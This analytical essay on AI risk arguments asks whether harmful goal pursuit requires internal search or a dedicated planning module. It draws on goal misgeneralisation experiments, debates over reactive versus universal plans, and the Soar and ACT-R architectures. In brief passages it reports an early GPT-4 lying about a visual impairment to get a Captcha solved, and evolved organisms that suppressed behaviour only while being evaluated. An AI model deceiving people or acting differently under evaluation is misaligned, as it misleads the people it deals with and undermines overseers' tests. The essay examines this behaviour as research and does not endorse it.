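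*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, where a system acts incompetently in a new setting, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues the wrong goal. Greater ability has opposite effects in the two cases. The paper describes a hypothetical system in which one part predicts the effects of actions and another part scores them. Better predictions make accidents rarer, but if the scores are wrong, they also make the system more effective at producing the wrong outcome. Misuse differs from both because the harmful aim belongs to a person. A thief who directs a capable agent might do as much damage as an agent with a bad goal of its own, but stopping the thief would normally remove the reason for the harm.

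Concealment doesn't always require forethought, although it is the feature that most obviously seems to. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when an experimenter was evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. Selection could produce this by favouring organisms that behaved differently under test, without any of them predicting anything. Concealment that evolved this way probably works only against checks much like the ones that produced it. Ngo and colleagues also describe an early version of GPT-4 that needed a human worker to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a visual impairment. The system lied to get past an obstacle, although the horizon was short.

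Premise 1 is reasonable if "dangerous in the relevant sense" refers to these features, and it is then close to a definition of the danger. The horizon should be measured for the whole system, including any program that keeps calling a model, because many short steps can add up to a long pursuit. A horizon can also span many steps in a short time, since a fast system might take thousands of steps before anybody looks. Neither the premise nor these points about the horizon refer to search.

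### The dispute over harm without search

Matthew Barnett argued that a trained system could do harm by pursuing the wrong thing even if it did no internal search. His example is the switch-case agent, which repeatedly observes the world, decides which of several states the world is in, and performs the sequence of actions prepared for that state. It never compares options or scores them against an objective.

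Barnett imagined training such an agent to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. The true mark of a landing pad is a pair of flags, but during training every pad also happens to be red. The agent may therefore learn these rules:

- If there is red ground to the left, run the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right one at 50.
- If there is red ground to the right, run the left thruster at 50 per cent and the right one at 45.
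- If the red ground is directly below, run both at 35 per cent.

In training, the lander reaches the pad every time. In a new place with a blue pad and a red crater, it steers competently into the crater. Barnett thought it as fair to say that the lander's goal differs from ours as to say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, since it correctly located the red ground. More accurate information about the terrain would not change where it lands.

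This lander is about as sophisticated as a thermostat. To explain how an agent with the same design could become seriously dangerous, Barnett imagined the same loop calling a huge collection of subroutines for tasks such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit to how competent such an agent could become.

Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, replied that this was still optimization, with a switch statement (the part of a program that picks an action according to the state) choosing the objective. He found it quite natural for an objective to have several pieces, and thought researchers could read a fixed list of cases fairly easily. He worried more about an objective that kept changing in response to the system's own optimization, as human goals seem to. He granted that simple agents like the lander could keep their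 skills in a new setting but not the intended goal. But he thought capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably needed optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain about that".

Barnett answered that an objective can be read into any behaviour. Suppose someone follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. You could say she is maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but this only repeats the instruction more awkwardly. You could likewise say that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the outputs its program gives. Barnett's practical concern was that a tool built to find the objective inside a network would fail if the network contained only a long list of cases.

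He is right about empty descriptions, and MacDermott and colleagues also have to avoid them when they choose which variables to measure. But a description of the lander in terms of a goal need not be empty. "It heads for red ground" is shorter than the lander's list of rules and also predicts what it will do on a planet it has never visited. On Dennett's approach, that is a good enough reason to attribute a goal to the lander, whether or not it uses search.

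A reader raised a harder objection, asking whether computing the fastest route to Paris isn't itself a search. The reader accepted that a big enough lookup table could in principle work without search, but doubted that it could compete, since humans search over possible actions even though evolution could have given them only bundles of rules. Barnett replied that his agent was allowed to search inside its subroutines, and that the fault lay in the outer loop, which called the wrong subroutine. The reader had thought Barnett meant agents with no search at all, and withdrew the objection.

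That reply preserves Barnett's original point that a goal can go wrong outside the part that searches. But it makes his agent much less useful against the four-premise argument, because the version without search only lands spacecraft, and the version that might be dangerous has search in its subroutines. A defender of premise 2 could accept everything he says about the lander and still hold that no system reaches a distant goal around obstacles without planning.

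Barnett also argued that humans are dangerous even though, he thought, they usually make decisions by relying mostly on learned rules of thumb and then comparing three or four options at most. A critic replied that the September 11 attackers must have compared plans. Barnett agreed that deliberation of that kind would count as search, but said he had meant typical actions, such as walking around or looking for food. This reply weakens his argument, because the human acts that most resemble the feared behaviour of AI are often planned. The prison example also supports the critic, because an hour of planning a day is enough to make a prisoner dangerous, even if habit explains the prisoner's behaviour during the other 23 hours.

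### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers later built agents that failed much as Barnett's lander does. In the best-known experiment, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way.

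Ngo and colleagues describe another of these experiments, in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents still competently collected keys, most of which were now useless. Barnett had already considered an agent of this kind as a thought experiment. He pointed out that an observer might think it was searching for ways to get more keys, when a simple network could do the same with two rules: go towards a key if one is visible, and otherwise follow the wall.

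The same question later arose for language models. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers even to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not wanted it to answer. Shah and colleagues (2022) speculated that it had learned to be helpful in a broader sense than intended, and Ngo and colleagues mention this conjecture.

Arghal and colleagues gave a newer language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts but still picked up the key in 17 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were mistakes, and three-quarters of those took it towards the key. Another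 maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

This is close to a devaluation test, because a key that opens nothing has lost its value. The model mostly passed, since it usually left the key alone when fetching it required a detour. Its bias towards keys was weak compared with its assigned goal, whereas the 2022 key collector pursued the wrong goal. The newer result is also not a pure case of goal misgeneralisation, because nobody had trained this model on mazes where keys were always useful. It may have learned to associate keys with usefulness from ordinary text, where keys usually matter.

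These experiments establish that training can produce a system that competently pursues something its designers did not intend. They do not show the kind of danger that premise 1 describes. The agent in the mazes with keys had at most 30 moves, and the agent in CoinRun had one level of a game. Nobody tried to stop either of them, and neither had anything to gain from hiding. The results also do not show whether the agents searched. Ngo and colleagues define planning towards a goal in much the same terms as the three tests for planning given earlier, and note that a single network could meet their definition without a separate planner. But Barnett's two rules would also be enough to collect keys in a small maze, though not to keep collecting them for months while people locked the doors, moved the keys and tried to switch the system off.

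## Can stored responses replace search?

In its strict sense, premise 2 is that no system can reach a distant goal around obstacles without comparing possible courses of action. A table that held the right action for every situation would refute it, because looking up an entry involves no comparison. For the delivery robot's tiny warehouse, 810 entries were enough. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued over whether anything similar could work in a more realistic world.

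### A response for every situation

Classical planning programs worked out a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. If something unexpected happened halfway, the rest of the sequence might be useless. Schoppers (1987) proposed an alternative, the universal plan, in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. His planning program receives a goal but no starting point, and prepares a reaction to each situation it can anticipate. The robot then senses which situation it is in and does what the plan prescribes. Schoppers imagined a baby knocking over some of the robot's blocks and moving others. Whatever the baby did, the robot would carry on from the new arrangement.

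The planner still searches, but it finishes before the robot starts work. *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989) describes the planner's rules as advice to a program that could already act without them. That program could usually find something to do next with some searching, but its choice might come too late or be seriously wrong.

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that universal plans would usually be far too big. He defined a universal plan as any function that assigns to each possible situation an action the agent can carry out immediately. Without the requirement that actions be immediate, the plan could contain the entry "think about it", and the agent would be an ordinary planner.

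Suppose the agent has *n* yes-or-no sensors and any combination of readings is possible. There are then 2^n situations. If it also has *a* actuators, each either on or off, the number of possible universal plans is

(2^a)^(2^n)

Ginsberg compared this with the number of electronic circuits that could carry out a plan. He considered circuits built from gates with two inputs and one output, of which there are 16 types. Each input can come from any gate or sensor, so the number of circuits with *g* gates is at most

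16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

For there to be as many circuits as plans, *g* has to grow roughly as fast as 2^n.

An agent with 30 on/off sensors can face 1,073,741,824 situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act in each one, the number of possible plans has about 323 million digits. The number of circuits with a million gates has at most about 13 million digits, so these circuits can express only a tiny share of the plans. Circuits would need at least 20 million gates to express most of the plans, and each extra sensor roughly doubles that minimum.

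Current hardware can easily hold twenty million gates, and a table with a billion yes-or-no entries takes up only 134 megabytes. But each added sensor doubles the number of situations the table must cover, so the table soon outgrows any hardware. A black-and-white picture of 15 by 20 pixels has 300 sensors and about 2 × 10^90 possible situations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

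Ginsberg also doubted that useful plans would be simpler than average. If the baby kept moving his first block while he fetched the second, he would eventually try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The right choice would depend on many details, including his relationship to the baby. He accepted that stored reactions could handle walking or a video game, and that an agent could prepare for all reasonably likely situations. He concluded that such an agent must either plan again when something unlikely happens or remain limited by what its designers foresaw.

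### Blockhead and the fruitcake problem

One of Ginsberg's examples was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 (9!) ways, and he thought it impractical to specify an action for each arrangement unless the sensors did most of the processing.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered with Blockhead, a program that copies the rightmost stack of blocks. Chapman tried it on 45 blocks, which allow about 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in every arrangement. The part of the program that decides what to do has 152 gates.

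Blockhead uses markers to keep track of a few places in the scene and has no information about the rest. It first puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then up one block. It then moves the marker right, from stack to stack, until there are no more stacks in that direction. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy. If this block is labeled "e", for example, Blockhead finds an "e" block for the new stack and puts a second marker on it. It then moves a third marker from that block to the top of its pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the needed block, so Blockhead moves the top block of the pile to the table and checks again. Once the needed block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the routine. It stops when the first marker reaches empty space.

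Chapman gave two reasons why the counting argument does not apply to such a program. First, the world has structure. Blockhead only has to detect that some blocks are in the way, not which ones, so a huge number of arrangements call for the same action. The counting argument is about arbitrary functions, and the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Second, Blockhead has state, meaning memory. Its markers let it respond differently to identical sensor readings, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense cannot do.

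Ginsberg had noticed part of this problem himself. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so his count might seem to show that planning is impossible too. He replied that people can work out what to do, and that a machine could probably copy them because the world behaves predictably. But Chapman pointed out that if the world is predictable enough for a planner, it may also be predictable enough for a small set of reactions.

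Blockhead fails the first test for planning because it never forms a possible course of action. It also has no model of what its moves will lead to. But it makes dozens of moves towards a stack that does not exist yet, clearing obstacles on the way. This makes it a small counterexample to the strict version of premise 2.

Blockhead works in a world where mistakes are easy to undo, which limits what it proves. Putting an unwanted block on the table does no lasting harm, because Blockhead can always pick it up again. A robot that might run out of table space, or break a block by dropping it, could need to look ahead. Chapman called the problem trivial and wrote the program in a day. Its visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, which made seeing much easier than it would be for a real robot. Chapman accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans.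 He also accepted that Pengi, a more complex program of the same type that he had built with Philip Agre, could not cope with some kinds of new situation.

### Plans as caches

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans by comparing them to a cache, a store of results that a computer keeps to avoid working them out again. Storing reactions to whole classes of situations takes up space but saves time when the agent has to respond. Schoppers thought Ginsberg wanted too little storage and too much thinking, and that the best balance lay between the extremes.

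Five years later, Schoppers (1994) also challenged the size estimate in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, objecting that Ginsberg had treated the sensors as independent when many combinations of readings never occur. A world with *N* blocks has roughly N^N states, but the size of a universal plan for it grows only as N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N^3 is 729. The plans stay small because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if anything is on top of the block you need, move it" applies to every pair of blocks, so the plan does not have to list the pairs.

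In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thought Chapman accepted this distinction and objected only to the word "plan". In his first article, he had argued that caching does not solve the hard part of the problem, because a planner has to fill the cache and the agent must still work out what to do in situations the cache does not cover.

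This is a good objection to caching as a theory of intelligence, but it is less useful for defending premise 2. A trained network with an amortised policy resembles a cache filled during training. If the policy covers enough situations, the system can pursue a distant goal around obstacles without searching as it acts, and having done the search earlier does not reduce the harm it causes. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only goals that lead the system into situations where its stored responses are wrong.

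### What complexity theory rules out

Neither Ginsberg's count nor Chapman's program shows how large universal plans must be for ordinary planning problems. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved a more exact result. They considered problems in which a state is a list of true-or-false facts, and each action requires certain facts and changes others. They asked whether a universal plan could have three properties:

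- It takes up an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the problem, which means no faster than some fixed power of its size.
- It chooses each action in polynomial time.
- It reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.

They proved that no method can provide such plans for every problem of this kind unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most computer scientists believe the classes are different.

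The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle is a set of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and the solver must choose which letters are true so that every clause is true. Jonsson and colleagues built one planning problem for all puzzles with *n* letters, in which only the starting state depends on the puzzle. The actions set a letter to true or false, or tick off a clause that the chosen letters satisfy. The agent never needs more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions, which is 8,020 for ten letters. A small, fast universal plan for this problem would solve every puzzle of that size quickly, and an earlier theorem implies that the hierarchy would then collapse. The result applies to any method of finding the plan, including training a network for longer.

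Giving up either of the first two requirements makes the task easy, at least in principle. An agent with unlimited memory can store a complete table and look up each action quickly. If time is unlimited instead, a small program can make a new plan at every step and carry out only the first action. Jonsson and colleagues point out that this second method needs a planner that always finds a shortest plan. Suppose the goal is to switch on a heater, but the planner's plan always starts with flipping the switch of an irrelevant lamp. Each plan would work if carried out in full, but an agent that replans after every action will turn the lamp on and off forever and never reach the heater.

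A third method, choosing actions at random, uses very little memory and almost no computation. If every action has another that undoes it, an agent that does this will eventually reach any reachable goal. Jonsson and colleagues turned this into a universal plan that is small and quick to run at each step, but it can take many steps. In a world with only ten true-or-false facts, their most pessimistic bound on the average number of steps is over 500 million. In their experiments, a planner based on this idea was faster than a standard one on some problems and slower on others.

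Planning is hard even in worlds where every action has another that undoes it. Jonsson and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan exists in such a world is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them.

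In a neural network with a fixed number of layers, the time one forward pass takes grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. If the common belief is right, no such network can solve every planning problem in one pass, however well it has been trained. Depth is a further limit, because some calculations, such as the planning robot's calculation of distances from the desk, must be done in sequence. If each layer extends these distances by one cell, 50 layers can handle routes of up to 50 cells. A more efficient network might cover more cells per layer, but its depth stays the same however big the warehouse gets.

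Writing out intermediate steps lifts this limit. If the network writes down the distances it has found, the next forward pass can read them and continue from there, so ten passes could handle routes of 500 cells. The number of sequential steps then depends on how much the network writes, not how many layers it has. The hardest planning problems remain out of reach in practice, since they may require writing out exponentially many steps.

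However, these limits also apply to systems with a planning module. A dedicated search routine that must answer in polynomial time can't solve every planning problem, and neither can a person. The results show that some problems take any system a lot of time or memory to solve. They do not show that the system must spend the extra time comparing candidate plans, or that a separate part must do the computation.

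These results also concern the worst case. A class of problems counts as hard if some of its members are hard, even if most of those met in practice are easy. A long horizon isn't enough to make a problem hard, either. Jonsson and colleagues describe a puzzle with a row of switches, all off at the start, where the goal is to have only the last one on. The first switch can always move. Any other switch can move only when the one just before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. With three switches the shortest solution takes seven moves, and with 30 it takes more than a billion. Yet an agent can solve the puzzle without looking ahead at all, by following a short rule: move the first switch on every odd turn, and move the only other free switch on every even turn.

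It is an empirical question whether the tasks people care about are more like the logic puzzles or the switches. Chapman said he was sympathetic to Ginsberg's kind of argument because he had earlier used complexity to argue against planners. *Combining Reactivity and Deduction*, a set of course slides, quotes his 1987 view that the cases that come up in practice would not be easy for planning programs, and raises the question of whether this intuition is correct. But structure in the world can help a planner as much as it helps Blockhead, so it is hard to see why complexity should count against only one of them.

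### Does training favour search?

Even if stored responses could replace search, training might still tend to produce search. Hubinger and colleagues argued for this separately from their toy model. Some tasks need a very complicated policy, but training tends to favour simple ones. Search makes both possible, because a system can store a short procedure for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. For the delivery robot, the rule for working backwards from the desk takes a few lines of code in a warehouse of any size, while the table gets longer with every cell. If training favours short descriptions, it should therefore favour search.

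Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replied that this argument relies on the wrong measure of simplicity. (Gradient descent is the usual training algorithm.) That measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program for a task, and it doesn't measure how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it repeatedly until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it would need about 8 × 10^67 shuffles on average to sort a pack of 52 cards.

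Human programmers like short programs because their own time is more valuable than computer time. In gradient descent, by contrast, the size of the network fixes the amount of computation in advance, for instance at 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, and training adjusts the weights to get the best results within that limit. Computation used for search can't be used to improve the policy in other ways. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", and thought that any preference for short descriptions was too weak to change this.

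He allowed that search may still work better than stored responses in tasks with few regularities, such as solving random mazes, because a network has no shortcuts to learn there. He also noted that evolution was under more pressure than gradient descent to favour short descriptions, since a genome can hold only limited information about the brain, and that future training methods might have a similar limit. His argument applies only to search, so training could still produce a system that represents an outcome and steers towards it without searching, as a thermostat does.

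Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so a person who solves a problem by weighing a few dozen possibilities is searching very little. One reader defined search more broadly, as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan to solve it. People who are good at this spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and very little on listing possible actions. Vendrov objected that this definition would include methods that calculate the answer directly, such as solving a set of equations. Training may well favour search in the reader's sense, but search in that sense is little more than general problem-solving ability.

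Another reader asked what an algorithm as capable as a human but without search would look like. Vendrov admitted that he had given only a vague answer. He thought that humans owe their success more to language and accumulated culture than to individual search. The reader replied that culture and search could both matter, which seems right. John Wentworth replied that learned search would be more efficient than Vendrov assumed, because some heuristics are useful for almost any problem and a search can run further searches to solve subproblems.

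The four-premise argument works only if training produces no search and the heuristics also fail on long tasks, so neither side's position helps it much. If training favours search, premise 4 becomes doubtful. If training favours heuristics, premise 4 is more plausible, but only experiments can show how much the heuristics can do, and every long task that a network completes using them is evidence against premise 2.

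### What general agents must know about their world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, as a planner must, even if the agent is a table or a bundle of heuristics. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

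The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent has at least two possible actions and can see the whole state. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed policy for it, with no randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a set of alternative sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

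Richens and colleagues infer the agent's world model from its choices between alternatives. They give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. A competent robot will do whichever is more likely to work, so its choice is evidence of how likely each option is to work.

For example, suppose a robot gets up an icy ramp on 70 per cent of its attempts, and an outsider wants to estimate this figure. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways: turn left and then succeed on at most six of ten attempts at the ramp, or turn right and then succeed on more than six. The chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so a perfect agent turns right. If the outsider raises the threshold from six to seven, the chance of exceeding it is only 38 per cent, and it turns left. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The outsider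 only needs to see the robot's first turn for each goal, and never has to watch it attempt the ramp.

The estimate improves as the goals get deeper. If *P* is the true probability of some transition and *P̂* is the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with an even chance and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 90 per cent, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 1,001. The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand times, the first agent's error at depth 101 could be almost five times that probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about it.

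The result is different for a short-sighted agent, which cares only about the immediate outcome of its first action. Richens and colleagues construct one whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody could learn anything about them from its behaviour. A world model becomes necessary only when goals involve several steps.

They also tried a simpler version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's main assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

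Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that the theorem still holds without two of its assumptions. The agent can choose partly at random and not see the whole state, as long as its failure rate is below one half. At or above one half, the agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

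For agents without randomness, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The outsider can ask the agent to choose between one success and a run of failures. If the true chance of success is 30 per cent, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, since 0.7³ is about 0.34. But it prefers one success to four failures, since 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. From these two choices, the outsider can work out that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

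These results prove that the agent has a world model, but not that it has a planner. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. An enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Together, its entries would contain the probabilities, even though the table would never predict or evaluate anything. In Cifuentes's proof for partly hidden states, the best agent makes one sensible choice at the start and then moves at random until it succeeds. It can do this because the goal doesn't penalise delay, and Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if it did.

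The theorem also covers only agents that are good at achieving many goals. A system that pursues a single goal, however distant, may reveal very little about its environment. For general agents, though, the theorem makes the absence of a planner less reassuring. If someone extracts an accurate world model from such an agent, an ordinary search program can use it to plan for goals the agent was never trained to pursue.

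## Cognitive architectures that plan without a planning module

Chapman's Blockhead stacks blocks without planning, so it is evidence about premise 2. Premise 3 says that planning requires a dedicated component. To test it, we need a system that clearly plans and whose whole design we can inspect. Cognitive scientists have built such systems for decades as computer models of the human mind.

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed mechanisms behind human thinking, usually in the form of a working program. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) compares an architecture to a word processor, which offers the same commands whatever the document. An architecture produces behaviour only when combined with content, such as knowledge about blocks or baseball.

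In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a "standard model of the mind", which sets out what they thought their field agreed on. It draws on three architectures, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, and has modules for perception, movement, working memory (which holds whatever the system is currently dealing with), long-term knowledge of facts, and long-term knowledge of skills. It has no module for planning. Instead, the mind repeats a cycle, lasting about 50 milliseconds in humans, that selects one action to suit the current situation. In this model, planning and other complex behaviour arise from long sequences of these cycles.

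### Soar builds a tower

Laird and Rosenbloom began work on Soar with Allen Newell around 1980. Soar's skills are if-then rules. Some rules propose operators, which are actions such as moving a block or recalling a fact. Other rules create preferences among the proposed operators, and others carry out the chosen one. In each cycle, all the proposal and preference rules that match the situation fire, and then a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.

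The main example in Soar's manual has three blocks, A, B and C, next to each other on a table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top. Any block can go on either of the others, so the rules propose six moves. The manual's program treats all six as equally good and picks one at random.

Soar's tutorial *Planning and Learning* uses other puzzles to explain how to make such a program plan. The programmer removes the instruction that all moves are equally good, loads a file of general rules for comparing operators, and adds a few rules that recognise success and failure. If we make the same changes to the blocks program, Soar proposes six moves and has no basis for choosing among them. This tie is an impasse, a point where Soar's knowledge does not determine what to do next.

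The architecture responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse. In this substate, the comparison rules propose evaluating each of the six moves. Suppose Soar evaluates moving A onto B first. It creates a further substate containing a copy of the blocks and makes the move there, using the same rules that would make it in the original state. The tower isn't finished, so Soar continues from the new arrangement, where three possible moves produce another tie and another substate. With A on B, Soar can't reach the goal without first returning to an arrangement it has already been through, which the tutorial's rules count as a failure, so moving A onto B gets a bad evaluation.

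Suppose that Soar next evaluates moving B onto C. In the copy, it can then move B back to the table, B onto A, or A onto B. The last of these completes the tower. Soar now knows that moving B onto C lies on a path to success, and the comparison rules turn this into a preference for that move in the original state. The preference breaks the tie. Soar makes the move and deletes the substates, without evaluating the moves it has not yet tried. (If it had tried B onto A before B onto C, it would have found a solution with three moves instead of two, and might have settled for that.)

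Soar has planned here even in the strict sense, and it passes the three tests for planning given earlier. It also monitors the original situation while it searches. In an example from the manual, a child throws block A out of the window while Soar is working out which block to move. The choice no longer matters, so Soar drops the search.

### How Soar stops needing to search

When a substate produces a result, Soar's main learning mechanism, chunking, turns that result into a new rule. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts about the original situation that they relied on. Those facts become the new rule's conditions. For the blocks, chunking might produce the rule "if the goal is A on B on C, all three blocks are on the table, and moving B onto C is possible, prefer that move". The imagined second step would also produce a rule to prefer moving A onto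 B once B is on C.

The next time Soar runs on this problem, the first of these rules fires as soon as the six moves are proposed, and the second fires after the first move. Soar builds the tower in two moves without a tie, a substate or any search.

In Schoppers's terms, Soar is a planner that fills its own cache as it works. According to the tutorial, Soar learns rules that favour or avoid particular operators in particular situations, rather than a list of moves, so what it learns from one problem may help with part of another. An experienced Soar agent would build this tower without searching or following a stored sequence of moves, but it would search again if it needed a tower it had never built. For the same reason, failing to find search in a neural network while it does familiar tasks would be weak evidence for premise 4.

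Chunking can also store mistakes. In one of the tutorial's puzzles, missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. In one position, the program found that sending a missionary across alone led to failure. It learned a rule against sending one missionary, which also ruled out sending a missionary with a cannibal, a move it needed to solve the puzzle. The programmer had to change how the original rules described moves before chunking would produce a correct rule.

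The tutorial then adds a rough score for each position, which counts how many people have reached the far bank. These scores help the program find a solution much faster when chunking is off, but they make its performance worse when chunking is on, because the scores are sometimes wrong and chunking turns the resulting bad choices into rules. An agent that has stopped searching may therefore still act on errors from its earlier searches.

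### ACT-R's goal buffer

ACT-R and Soar are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) compares Soar with ACT-R's forerunner, Act\*. In Act\*, each rule is itself a step in solving the problem. Rules that match the same information compete, and a rule that has often succeeded is more likely to win.

Act\*'s rules explicitly set subgoals, such as getting B onto C before getting A onto B, and the architecture moves on to the next subgoal when one is achieved. Soar's architecture, by contrast, creates a subgoal only when it reaches an impasse. ACT-R keeps its current goal in a goal buffer, a small store that rules can read and change. The buffer does not compare possible futures, so an ACT-R model can look ahead only if its rules simulate a move, store the result and evaluate it, one cycle at a time.

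With practice, ACT-R also combines old rules into new ones, a process called production compilation. Like chunking, it replaces several steps with one. For example, if one rule recalls that C belongs at the bottom of the tower and another then moves B onto C, the combined rule moves B onto C without recalling anything.

ACT-R's goal buffer is much like the "goal slot" in Carlsmith's description of a clean system. An architecture can therefore store its goal in a separate place without having a separate part for planning.

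### What planning needs instead of a module

The manual's random program has no description of its goal. One rule detects the finished tower and stops the program. To plan as the tutorial describes, an agent needs a description of its goal in working memory, so that it can compare predicted results with that goal.

Soar also needs a way to predict what its actions will do. When Soar solves a puzzle internally, the rules that make a move can also simulate it. For actions in an outside world, a programmer must usually write extra rules to simulate their effects. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes other options, such as learning the effects of actions from memories of past events. Soar's spatial-visual system, which works with images and three-dimensional scenes, can also simulate a vehicle moving along a path and detect whether it would hit something.

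Finally, the agent needs a way to detect when it doesn't know what to do and to work on the problem before it acts. Soar does this through impasses. When time is short, Soar can end this process early and make a rough or even random choice.

Any of these abilities can exist in a system that never plans. A thermostat has a goal setting, and a weather model makes predictions. But a system that had all of them might well be able to plan, even if nobody could find a planning module in it. So it makes sense for researchers looking for planning in a neural network to look for these abilities as well as for a planner.

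### Is the impasse mechanism a planning module?

A defender of premise 3 might reply that Soar's impasse mechanism is a planning module under a different name. The mechanism is a fixed part of the architecture, and the look-ahead in the blocks example could not happen without it.

However, this mechanism does much more than planning. Lehman and colleagues use it in a model of a baseball pitcher, Joe Rookie, who must choose between a curve ball and a fast ball. The choices tie, so Soar creates a substate. The model copies details of the current situation into the substate until one triggers a memory, without simulating either pitch. It is windy, the batter is left-handed, and Joe remembers a game when someone threw a fast ball in those conditions and the batter hit a home run. The model chooses the curve ball and learns a rule that applies to any left-handed batter on a windy day, because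 this batter's identity played no part in the decision.

Impasses also help Soar carry out complicated actions. If a robot running Soar decides to fetch an object but has no rule for doing so, it reaches an impasse. In the substate, it breaks the task into smaller steps, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Soar can also use a substate to ask a person for advice. Removing the impasse mechanism would eliminate all these abilities along with planning, so the mechanism is better described as a general response to missing knowledge than as a planning module.

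The tutorial's file of comparison rules is a stronger candidate. It is designed to evaluate operators, it works for many different puzzles, and a programmer can delete it while the rest of Soar keeps running, so it may pass the earlier test for a module. The file cannot plan on its own, since it relies on impasses, the decision procedure and the rules that make the moves. But a chess program's search routine also relies on other parts, such as the rules of chess, and people would still call the routine a planner.

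The defender can therefore save premise 3, at least for this program, by counting a body of knowledge as a component. But this makes premise 4 much harder to support, because the knowledge that training stores in a network's weights might include general methods for comparing actions. If only parts of the architecture count as components, premise 4 is easy to check, but Soar is a counterexample to premise 3.

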